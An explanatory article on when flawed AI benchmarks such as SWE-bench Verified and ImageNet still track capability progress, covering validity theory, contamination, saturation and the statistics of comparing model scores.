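# When an imperfect AI benchmark is still a useful measure of capability progress

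## What a benchmark is and when it counts as a useful proxy

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label or software faults to repair. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the rise of the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. It had competing groups work on the same problem and tested their systems on data the systems had not seen. Developers now quote benchmark scores whenever they release a model. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), the European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

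A benchmark scores a model on a particular set of tasks, but people usually want to know the model's capability, meaning what it can do across the whole class of such tasks, most of which nobody has tested. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts capability, which is an abstract quantity, with a person's height, which anyone can measure directly. The score therefore serves as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for capability. Every benchmark is an imperfect proxy because some tasks contain mistakes, models have sometimes seen the answers, and no set of tasks covers the whole class. The practical question is when an imperfect benchmark still shows how capability is changing.

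### From task to score

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of software repair, is a convenient example because each step is easy to follow. Its tasks come from 12 open-source projects written in Python. Each task is based on a problem that a user reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, and that the project's maintainers later resolved. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened.

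One of those tasks, which appears in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), concerns SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives the text of that report and the project's code from before the repair, and its attempt consists of edits to that code. The grader is a set of tests that the model never sees. Some of them failed before the maintainers' repair and passed after it. For this task, the added test is a single line that checks that `kernS` now turns the reported expression into the right formula. Other tests passed both before and after the repair, and they catch an edit that fixes one thing but breaks another. The attempt counts only if it passes every test.

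The score is an average. Write *g*ᵢ = 1 if the grader accepts the attempt at task *i*, and *g*ᵢ = 0 if it does not. Over *N* tasks the pass rate is

*p* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*.

When OpenAI released the subset, its model GPT‑4o had a pass rate of 33.2%, or 166 tasks out of 500.

That figure depends on both the model and its harness, which consists of the software that shows the model the files, the tools it can use and the settings of the run. OpenAI noted that on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, GPT‑4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

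The grader can also be wrong. Another task in the original SWE-bench came from a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, who noticed that a setting called `copy` had no effect and asked whether they had missed something. A sensible programmer might make the setting work, but the hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting is obsolete, using the exact wording the maintainers chose in a discussion the model cannot see. This task is faulty, as is any task whose grader rejects right answers, accepts wrong ones, or requires something the prompt does not state.

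### Reliability, validity and two ways a benchmark wears out

A score can be repeatable and still be poor evidence of what it is meant to measure. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement comes out the same when someone repeats it. Construct validity, as Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it in *Measuring what Matters*, is the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing it is meant to measure. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by several of the same researchers, gives the example of LinkedIn, which tells players of its puzzle games that they are smarter than 95% of chief executives, based on how fast they finished. A player's times might be reliable, staying steady from week to week, and still be poor evidence of who is smarter.

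Two further terms, contamination and saturation, describe what happens to a benchmark as it ages. A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. This is like giving students the exam questions in advance, which helps them even if they have not memorised the answers. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark can tell models apart only while they score in the middle of its range, which models now pass through quickly. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) reported that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, had lasted remarkably well but was by then clearly saturated.

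### The standard, and three conclusions it applies to

Whether a benchmark with such defects is still useful depends on how much they change the conclusions people draw from its scores.

Freiesleben and Zezulka, who are philosophers of science, give the idea a compact form,

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*,

where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is a set of further assumptions and *I* is the inference. Scores imply a conclusion only together with assumptions, such as that the models had not trained on the test data. On this account validity belongs to the inference and not to the benchmark. One benchmark can therefore support one conclusion and fail to support another, depending on which assumptions each of them needs.

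Three conclusions matter most for tracking progress: which model is better (*ordering*), how good a model is (*level*), and how fast models are improving (*pace*).

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and three models, released six months apart, can do 40, 60 and 80 of them. Suppose also that 20 of the tasks have faulty graders that mark every correct answer wrong. If those 20 tasks are no harder or easier than the rest, each model loses a fifth of its score.

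| | Model A (January) | Model B (July) | Model C (next January) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graders sound | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| 20 faulty tasks | 32% | 48% | 64% |
| 20 faulty tasks, and A trained on their solutions | 52% | 48% | 64% |

In the second row, the ordering is correct but the level is too low. Model C appears to fail more than a third of the tasks, when it really fails a fifth. The pace is partly right. The gains are still equal from one release to the next, so a reader can tell that progress is steady, but each gain appears to be 16 points instead of 20. A model that could do every task would score only 80%, and because no later model could score higher, the flat line would look like a halt in progress.

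In the third row, only model A is contaminated. It has trained on the maintainers' solutions to the faulty tasks, so it reproduces the exact wording that the tests require and passes all 20. It now ranks above model B, which is better at programming. Similarly, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports evidence that real models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, because they had information that the task descriptions left out.

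A flaw that affects all models about equally tends to distort their scores but not their ranking, while a flaw that favours some models can distort both. The best-known real case of a ranking that stayed stable comes from ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set using the original method. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, uses this result to argue that a benchmark can guide research without certifying that a system is ready for use. He cautions that the retest is "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks".

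A benchmark's ranking of models sometimes depends on how its questions were chosen. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes an experiment with adversarial filtering, which makes a test harder by removing the questions that are easy for a chosen model. Every model scored lower on the filtered tests, but the order of the models changed with the choice of filtering model. A model ranked lower when an earlier version of it had done the filtering.

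### The dispute over general ability

The argument so far assumes that a benchmark stands for some class of tasks. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, dispute that assumption for benchmarks of general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that a dataset is similarly finite and specific, and comes from a particular place and time, so success on it cannot measure "visual understanding" or "language understanding" in general.

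Raji and colleagues base their case on how two famous benchmarks were assembled. The creators of GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down largely for practical reasons, such as licensing and awkward file formats. They did not first work out which skills language understanding requires and then choose tasks to cover them. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Yet in 2021 Microsoft called a model's result on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, an important milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks would not make such benchmarks complete. They "do not deny the utility of such benchmarks," but they want benchmarks to test concrete, well-scoped tasks, and other methods, such as audits and error analysis,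 to address broader questions.

Benchmark tasks are rarely a sample of anything in particular, which seems a stronger reason for doubt than the fact that a benchmark is finite. An opinion poll is finite too, but a thousand people can represent a country if the pollster picks them at random. Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 17.1% used random sampling to choose any of their tasks. They also found that 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A benchmark without that evidence may still be a good proxy, but its users can't know whether it is.

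Defenders of benchmarks point to their track record. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts the standard criticisms as true but still credits benchmarks with driving the field's progress. Even *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) accepts that benchmarks can rank models reliably across related tasks when those models have trained on the same data. This condition is restrictive because today's competing models have trained on different data.

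A more direct reply to Raji and colleagues is that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even when the subjects seem unrelated, as Epoch AI observes in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). If scores on a mathematics test and a coding test rise together, both tests may measure some general ability. But Epoch AI does not consider the question settled, because companies may simply work on each subject separately before every release, which would raise the scores together without any common ability.

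Defenders of benchmarks also argue that the alternatives have flaws. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) think that benchmark scores can overstate capability, because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for. Scores can also understate it, as when a website's anti-bot check stops a model that could otherwise do the task. They propose giving an AI agent one long real-world task and reading the record of what it did. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published on Apple's App Store, at a cost of about $1,000 and with one avoidable human intervention. This is good evidence that an agent can do such a task, but Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used to rank two models, because with so few runs, luck may outweigh the difference between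 them. Other groups would also struggle to repeat the trial exactly. Kapoor and colleagues still consider benchmarks highly useful and recommend running such trials alongside them.

Critics and defenders of a benchmark can both be right. Raji and colleagues object to the claim that it measures general ability, while most defenders claim that it ranks models in the right order.

### Why the standard needs checks that a benchmark can fail

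"No benchmark is perfect" is true of good and bad benchmarks alike, so it gives no reason to trust any particular one and can easily become an excuse. When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro as "not perfect" but less contaminated. It later withdrew that recommendation after estimating, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI had sincerely acknowledged that the benchmark was imperfect, but it had not said how large the flaws were or which conclusions they affected.

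The proxy standard can be abused in the same way, because anyone can call a benchmark useful "for tracking progress" and dismiss each flaw as it is found. Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt a procedure from educational testing that prevents this: state the intended conclusion, state what must be true for it to follow, look for evidence for and against it, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The conclusion has to come first so that evidence can count against it. With the invented models, the claim "C is better than B" should be dropped if repeated runs put B ahead as often as C, or if C's lead disappears on tasks that neither model could have seen. The claim "C can do 64% of these tasks" should be dropped once someone reads the 20 faulty graders and discovers the faults, although the ranking of B and C still holds.

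## Deciding what the score has to support

Before looking at any scores, the evaluator should write down the claim they are meant to support, the decision that depends on it, and the consequences of being wrong. A small company choosing between two coding models might write: "Model Q repairs faults in Python code like ours more often than model P. If so, we will switch to Q. If we are wrong, we lose a month's subscription." A hospital might write: "This model answers patients' questions about drug doses safely. If so, patients can use it without a nurse checking. If we are wrong, someone may take a fatal dose." A clear lead on a relevant benchmark could be enough to justify the company's switch, but not to justify removing the nurse's check, because the better of two models may still be dangerous.

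### Four uses of a score

| Use | Typical question | What the score must get right | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a developer's own work | Is this version better than the last? | Ordering, among one developer's versions | Mostly the developer |
| Comparing models | Which of these should we use? | Ordering, across developers, and level if "none" is a possible answer | Whoever chooses the model |
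| Tracking the field's pace | How fast are models improving? | Pace | Anyone who plans around the trend |
| Clearing a model for release or regulation | Is this model good enough, or safe enough? | Level, in the setting where people will use it | Users and the public |

An imperfect benchmark is easiest to use when a developer is comparing two versions of its own model. Both versions usually run in the same harness and share much of their training data, so most flaws in the benchmark affect them similarly and don't change which one ranks higher. A customer comparing models from rival companies can't assume this, because one company may have trained on tasks like the benchmark's while the other did not.

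The pace of progress is harder to measure than the order of the models. Scores of 40, 60 and 80 put three models in the same order as scores of 40, 75 and 80, but the first set shows steady progress and the second shows a large gain followed by a small one. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a study of ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, in which experts relabelled the images and allowed several correct labels for each. Rankings stayed largely the same under different scoring rules, but the gains from one model to the next shrank. A researcher could have used either set of labels to find out which model was better, but would have got different answers about how fast the field was improving.

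Clearing a model for release requires knowing how well it performs, though not always exactly. Suppose a hospital requires 95% correct answers, the model scores 70%, and reviewers find that faulty graders lowered its score by at most 10 points. The model fails because even its corrected score would be at most 80%. If it had scored 90% with the same grading faults, the hospital couldn't have told whether it met the requirement.

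### Compass and certificate

Koyejo starts from a recurring argument. A policy researcher complains that benchmarks are broken, since a high score is almost no evidence that a system is fit for a real setting. A machine-learning researcher replies that the field would be lost without them. Koyejo thinks both are right because they have different uses of the score in mind. The policy researcher objects to using it as a certificate, which has to justify trust in a system. The machine-learning researcher defends using it as a compass, which only has to improve the search for better systems.

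The distinction goes back to Michael Scriven, who in 1967 separated two kinds of evaluation of educational and social programmes. Formative evaluation takes place during development and helps people improve what they are making, while summative evaluation comes at the end and judges whether it works. A teacher's comments on a draft essay are formative, and the final grade is summative. Summative evaluation requires a score whose level is reliable. For formative evaluation, the level can be unreliable as long as the score correctly shows which model is better, as it did when ImageNet models kept their order on a new test set.

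Koyejo also separates who acts on a score from how they read it. These are easy to confuse because developers usually want to know whether a model is improving, while outsiders usually want to know what level it has reached. A score can mislead when someone applies it to a use it wasn't produced for without new evidence, for example by treating first place in a ranking as proof that a model is safe.

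The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. A team that misreads a formative score loses a training cycle chasing an improvement that isn't there, but the loss is limited and falls on the people who took the risk. A summative mistake lets an unready system reach users who had no part in the measurement. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a small pilot before committing, but a regulator often can't. Many of its powers, such as recalls and liability, apply only after harm has occurred. To act earlier, it needs public, standardised evidence, and it has to expect companies to optimise for whatever threshold it sets. The European Union, for example, uses benchmarks to help identify models that pose systemic risks. Koyejo notes that certificates exist for medical devices and aircraft, but that there is no general one for open-ended AI systems.

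This seems right about the evidence each use needs, but it slightly oversimplifies the consequences of being wrong. When a whole field follows a benchmark that points in the wrong direction, many groups that had no say in its design waste their work, a danger Koyejo acknowledges. The distinction also leaves out the pace of progress. A compass shows direction but not speed, so someone can be right that each new model beats the last and still be badly wrong about how much better it is. Evidence that a benchmark ranks models correctly is therefore not enough to justify a forecast based on its trend line.

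### How practitioners use scores

In September 2024, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who work with AI models about how they use benchmark results (*More than Marketing?*, 2024). Eight worked in product, eight in research and three in policy. All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed over whether a better score was reason enough to act.

Benchmark scores often influenced decisions in research. One team leader said that a paper whose method did not beat the benchmark would not get published. In product work, a software developer had never seen anyone decide whether to launch a product because of a benchmark. A policy researcher explained that advising governments requires knowing what a model can do in absolute terms, which is much harder to establish than which of two models is better.

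Some interviewees' examples show why a level is hard to interpret. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not for judging which of two people is healthier. Another imagined a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. A law firm could not tell from these scores whether to rely on the models or wait for 95% or 99%. If human lawyers scored 60% on the same questions, the models would be doing very well.

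Hardy and colleagues also found that a low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it accepted. This makes sense when the benchmark tests something the job requires, because a model that fails the test will probably fail at the job, while one that passes may still lack other skills. But ruling a model out for a low score assumes that the test gave it a fair chance. GPT‑4's very low score on SWE-bench Lite with an early harness, for example, would have ruled it out unfairly.

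The study is small and relies on participants' descriptions of their own behaviour, which may be inaccurate. Sixteen of the 19 participants were men, and few had decided against using benchmarks. Koyejo, who cites the study in support of the compass argument, is also one of its authors. The coded interviews are also less tidy than the headline finding. Ten passages were tagged as describing a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing one that a result influenced, and two as describing one that a result did not influence. The interviews are good evidence that people expect different things from the same score, but they can't show whether the researchers interviewed were right to be satisfied with it.

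### Validity belongs to an argument

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models existed. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". In their invented example, scores on test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. As a statement about sweating, this needs no interpretation. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also be upset by the news.

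More evidence can help decide between the two explanations. In the example, X also correlates with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims, so ambition now looks like a poor explanation. Until such evidence is available, Cronbach and Meehl would accept a test as a source of suggestions but not as the basis for a final decision, which is close to Koyejo's distinction.

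Later theorists of testing developed the idea. Samuel Messick pointed out that skills irrelevant to what a test is meant to measure can raise scores as well as lower them. Michael Kane treated validation as an argument from the score to a particular interpretation or use, and compared its steps to the spans of a bridge, which is unusable if one span fails. A rival view, associated with the psychologist Denny Borsboom, holds that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure causes the differences in scores, which makes validity a property of the test rather than of the argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two views compatible, because Borsboom's concerns what validity is and Kane's concerns how to find out whether a test has it.

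Kane's approach, applied to benchmarks, splits a conclusion into smaller inferences. *Generalisation* extends a result from the benchmark's own items to new items drawn in the same way. It holds if the test items are a large enough random sample and the model has not trained on them. *Extrapolation* extends the result to other benchmarks for the same kind of task, and requires performance to hold up when the data and the scoring rule change. *Conceptualisation* extends it to the task in the abstract, such as image classification, and requires the benchmark to capture what matters about that task. Each step keeps the earlier conditions and adds new ones, so a more abstract conclusion needs more evidence and can fail in more ways.

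The best reported error rate on ImageNet fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that such figures don't show how often models misclassify images in general, because accuracy drops sharply on new image collections and even after slight changes to the pictures. ImageNet's ranking of models is much better supported. In one experiment, 16 models kept almost the same order on other image-classification tasks.

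The other case is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which researchers submitted 160 models that predicted how 15-year-olds were faring, using survey data on more than 4,200 American families. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The ranking meant little, because the winner for grades changed in more than half of the test sets that researchers resampled from the data. The low scores meant more, because every model did badly. They support the claim that such outcomes are hard to predict from the data researchers usually have, but not the stronger claim that the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, because interviews with 40 of the families revealed factors the survey had missed. For example, one girl got better grades than the models predicted thanks to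 a strong network of people outside her immediate family.

### From passing tasks to being better at software engineering

Suppose model P passes 300 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, model Q passes 350, and a customer concludes that Q is better at software engineering. That conclusion depends on a chain of claims, each with its own assumption.

1. Q solved more of these tasks than P. This assumes that the graders are right, or that their mistakes affect both models equally.
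2. Q is better at these tasks, and was not just luckier or better equipped. This assumes that the lead is larger than the variation between repeated runs, and that the harness suited both models equally well.
3. Q would also solve more new tasks of this kind, meaning faults that users report in established Python projects. This assumes that Q did not get its lead by training on the 500 tasks, and that those tasks are fairly typical.
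4. Q is better at repairing code in general. This assumes that a ranking based on 12 open-source Python projects also holds for other languages and for companies' private code.
5. Q is better at software engineering. This assumes that skill at repairing reported faults goes together with the rest of the job, such as deciding what to build, designing code that others can maintain, and noticing faults that nobody has reported.

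Generalizing from Python to code in general has less support than it may appear to. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) present a tool that searches the items of more than 20 benchmark suites for those relevant to a given use. When they searched for programming in Go, another widely used language, they found far fewer relevant items than for Python. A "programming" score may therefore mostly measure Python. They also found that a group of mid-sized models ranked differently on writing functions depending on which subset of relevant items was used. Q may still lead in Go, but a customer who writes Go has little evidence that it would.

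Confidence can fall quickly when a conclusion depends on several assumptions. If each of the five assumptions had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance that all five held. If one failed, Q might still be the better software engineer, but the scores would no longer be a good reason to think so. A company that only wants faults repaired in Python code doesn't need the assumptions about other languages and the rest of the job. The chance that the remaining three all hold is higher, at 0.9³, or about 73%.

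Buying Q is a further step, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call a decision inference. It is justified only if the rule "buy the model with the higher score" reflects the buyer's real costs and benefits, is fair to the groups it affects, and has no harmful side effects. Q might not be worth its price even if it were better at everything on the list.

### How much evidence benchmarks come with

The review by Bean and colleagues shows how often the creators of benchmarks provide evidence for such a chain. The researchers started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT‑4o mini, screened out all but 522. Experts then removed 77 by hand, which left 445. For each paper, one expert recorded what the benchmark was meant to measure, how its creators chose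 and scored the tasks, and what they claimed. A second expert independently reviewed 46 of the papers. Agreement between the two averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

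The review's count of papers with evidence of construct validity, 53.4%, is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design came closer to what users want. Stronger kinds of evidence were rarer: 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measure something similar, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which analysed 56 benchmarks using results from 53 models, reports that few benchmarks, if any, have been properly validated. This weakens comparisons between benchmarks, because a new benchmark that agrees with an old one may share its faults.

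Bean's review recorded what each paper reported, so a benchmark without validity evidence is untested rather than invalid. The review also gave every benchmark equal weight, whether thousands of researchers use it or none do. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes further than the data support when it concludes from the review that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless". According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, a benchmark whose scores respond to a meaningful change in a model can be useful even if it is a poor measure of any broad capability. The same survey warns policymakers not to treat benchmark results alone as proof of safety.

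### Whether the eight recommendations ask too much

Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations for benchmark creators: define what the benchmark measures, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose representative tasks, explain the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim of validity. They don't expect every benchmark to meet every item on their checklist, and suggest that creators publish the checklist with a reason for each item they skip.

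They are fairly lenient in their own worked example. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, came without an error analysis, and contamination has probably raised its scores over time. They still call it generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics, and they object mainly to people treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

A benchmark used only to rank models can be adequate without following every recommendation. ImageNet's photographs came disproportionately from the United States, yet its rankings of models held on other image collections. For this purpose, evidence that the ranking holds on other samples can replace a representative sample.

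Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues take a stricter view in *Position*, a paper on medical benchmarks. They argue that a benchmark can measure progress only if it captures the real tasks it is supposed to represent. Popular medical benchmarks consist of licensing exam questions, and when the researchers tested some of them against real clinical data, they found significant gaps in validity. They are right that a ranking applies to a particular task, and that better exam results may be progress only at exams. But an exam need not resemble clinical work to be a useful proxy for it. It is enough that models that do better on the exam also do better at clinical work, though whoever claims this must show it.

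Measuring the pace of progress demands more of a benchmark than ranking models does, and here the advice to keep unrelated skills out of the score matters a great deal. Bean and colleagues note that complicated instructions can hurt weaker models more than stronger ones. Suppose an early model knows 50 of 100 answers but loses 15 of them by formatting its replies wrongly, while a later model knows 70 and loses none. The benchmark ranks the two correctly, but it shows a gain of 35 points when the real gain in knowledge was 20. The eight recommendations include more than ranking requires, but they are not enough for measuring pace, because none of them covers whether a 10-point gain near the bottom of the scale represents as much progress as one near the top.

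Statistical comparison is the hardest recommendation to waive, because developers, customers, forecasters and regulators all need to know whether a result would hold up in a second run. Of the papers in the review, 84% reported neither an uncertainty estimate nor a statistical test.

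## Checking that a difference exceeds noise and setup effects

When one model beats another by two points, it may be more capable, or it may have been lucky or had better testing conditions. Luck causes random error, which varies from run to run and shrinks as the evaluator collects more data. Unequal conditions, such as more memory for one model's programs, cause setup error, which shifts a score in the same direction every time, so collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

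### The standard error of a pass rate

Imagine that a benchmark's *N* tasks are random draws from a very large pool, and that the model would pass a share *p* of the whole pool. Each result is then 1 with probability *p* and 0 with probability 1 − *p*. Its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of passes has a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*). The pass rate is that number divided by *N*, which divides the variance by *N*² and leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the true one:

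SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

For a model that passes 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time, so the model's true rate plausibly lies between 76.5% and 83.5%. Halving that range would take four times as many tasks.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Suppose model A passes 405 of the 500 tasks (81%) and model B passes 395 (79%). If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, their variances would add, and the 2-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. But both models attempted the same tasks, and they tend to pass the same ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends comparing models task by task, which removes much of the noise their scores share.

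Say that A alone solves 40 tasks, B alone solves 30, and they get the same result on the other 430. Score each task +1 if only A solves it, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. The average is 10/500, or 2 points, and its standard error is

√((70/500 − 0.02²)/500) ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 points. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 1.3 points in B's favour to 5.3 in A's. Only the 70 tasks on which the models disagree carry any information about which is better, and a fair coin tossed 70 times would split at least as unevenly as 40 to 30 more than a quarter of the time. The split would have to be about 44 to 26, a gap of 3.6 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

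An evaluator can estimate how small a difference a benchmark can detect before running anything. Under assumptions Miller considers reasonable, a benchmark needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true 3-point difference 80% of the time. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, calculate that single runs on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified can detect a difference of about 5 points that often. With only the 45 hardest tasks, they could not detect even the largest possible difference that often.

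### Related tasks and repeated runs

The formula for the standard error treats every task as independent evidence, which is wrong when tasks come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so those questions together provide little more evidence than one would. When Miller accounted for this grouping using real results, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. SWE-bench Verified may have a similar problem, since its 500 tasks come from only 12 projects.

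A model can also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two variances, and repeated attempts reduce only the prediction noise. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is evenly spread, answering every question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

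In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured prediction noise by running three models in two harnesses ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. They did this at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Small differences early in a run can decide the result. In two attempts at one task, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then planned to "search for" a piece of code in the first attempt and to "check" the source code in the second. In the first attempt, it looked in a single file and put its edit in the wrong place, while in the second it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

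Both attempts used a temperature of zero, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time. In practice, answers still vary because of how the hardware processes requests. The setting can also change what the evaluator is measuring. One model averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero.

At the typical variation Bjarnason and colleagues found, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Those numbers apply to comparing agents on the same 500 tasks, and claims about new tasks remain less certain. For example, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one harness, which gives a single run a standard error of about 2.15 points, while its ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Since variances add, unlimited reruns would reduce the standard error only to about √(2.15² − 1.1²), or 1.85 points, and reducing it further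 would take more tasks.

These formulas also assume that the tasks are a random sample, which few benchmarks use, and that the grader is correct. A faulty task can produce the same wrong grade on every run, so a score can have a tiny standard error and still be very inaccurate.

### Choosing benchmarks and questions with less noise

Some benchmarks separate models better than others. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this for developers, who often train small models to make decisions about a large one, such as which data to use. It defines signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints (the copies saved during training), measured as the standard deviation of those scores divided by their average.

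The ratio of signal to noise matters more than either alone. Suppose models' scores range from 40% to 60% on one benchmark, with noise of 5 points, and from 48% to 52% on another, with noise of half a point. The ratio is 20/5 = 4 for the first benchmark and 4/0.5 = 8 for the second, so the second separates models more reliably despite its narrower range.

To test the idea, Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 datasets and checked how often small models ranked two datasets in the same order as larger ones did. Across benchmarks, this "decision accuracy" had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, while signal alone and noise alone predicted it poorly.

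They then tried three ways to improve the ratio. The first was to keep only the 16 subjects with the best ratios in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, which raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points even though the test became much shorter. The second was to average each model's last few checkpoints, which raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on a combined score from 30 benchmarks. The third was to replace right-or-wrong grading with a measure of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, this raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and decision accuracy from 68.3% to 95.3%.

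This is good evidence that the ratio helps developers choose between training options. It is weaker evidence about comparisons between finished models from different companies, because the experiments covered only noise during training. A high ratio also doesn't show that a benchmark measures the right thing. If some of the models had seen the answers, the range of scores could widen, which would increase the "signal".

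Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, reduce noise by giving each model questions suited to its ability. A question that a model is almost certain to get right says little about how good the model is, and neither does one that it is almost certain to get wrong. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, borrows a formula from educational testing for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

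*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The information a question provides is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when *P* is one half. If two questions discriminate equally well, one that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly is about five times as informative as one it has a 95% chance of answering correctly.

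The researchers estimated *a* and *b* for every question from the results of 102 earlier models. After each answer from a new model, the program estimates the model's ability, *θ*, and selects the most informative question for that estimate. It stops after a set number of questions and reports the final estimate of *θ* as the score, instead of a pass rate.

With 50 questions per benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking cut the step-to-step variation in scores during training to about a third of that of random selection (6.5 against 19.1 on the paper's measure). It also predicted a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same ability more accurately, with an average error of 8.8 places instead of 15.2. The method rarely chose mislabelled questions, which tend to be poor at separating strong models from weak ones. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared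 with 0.01 in a set chosen by Fluid Benchmarking.

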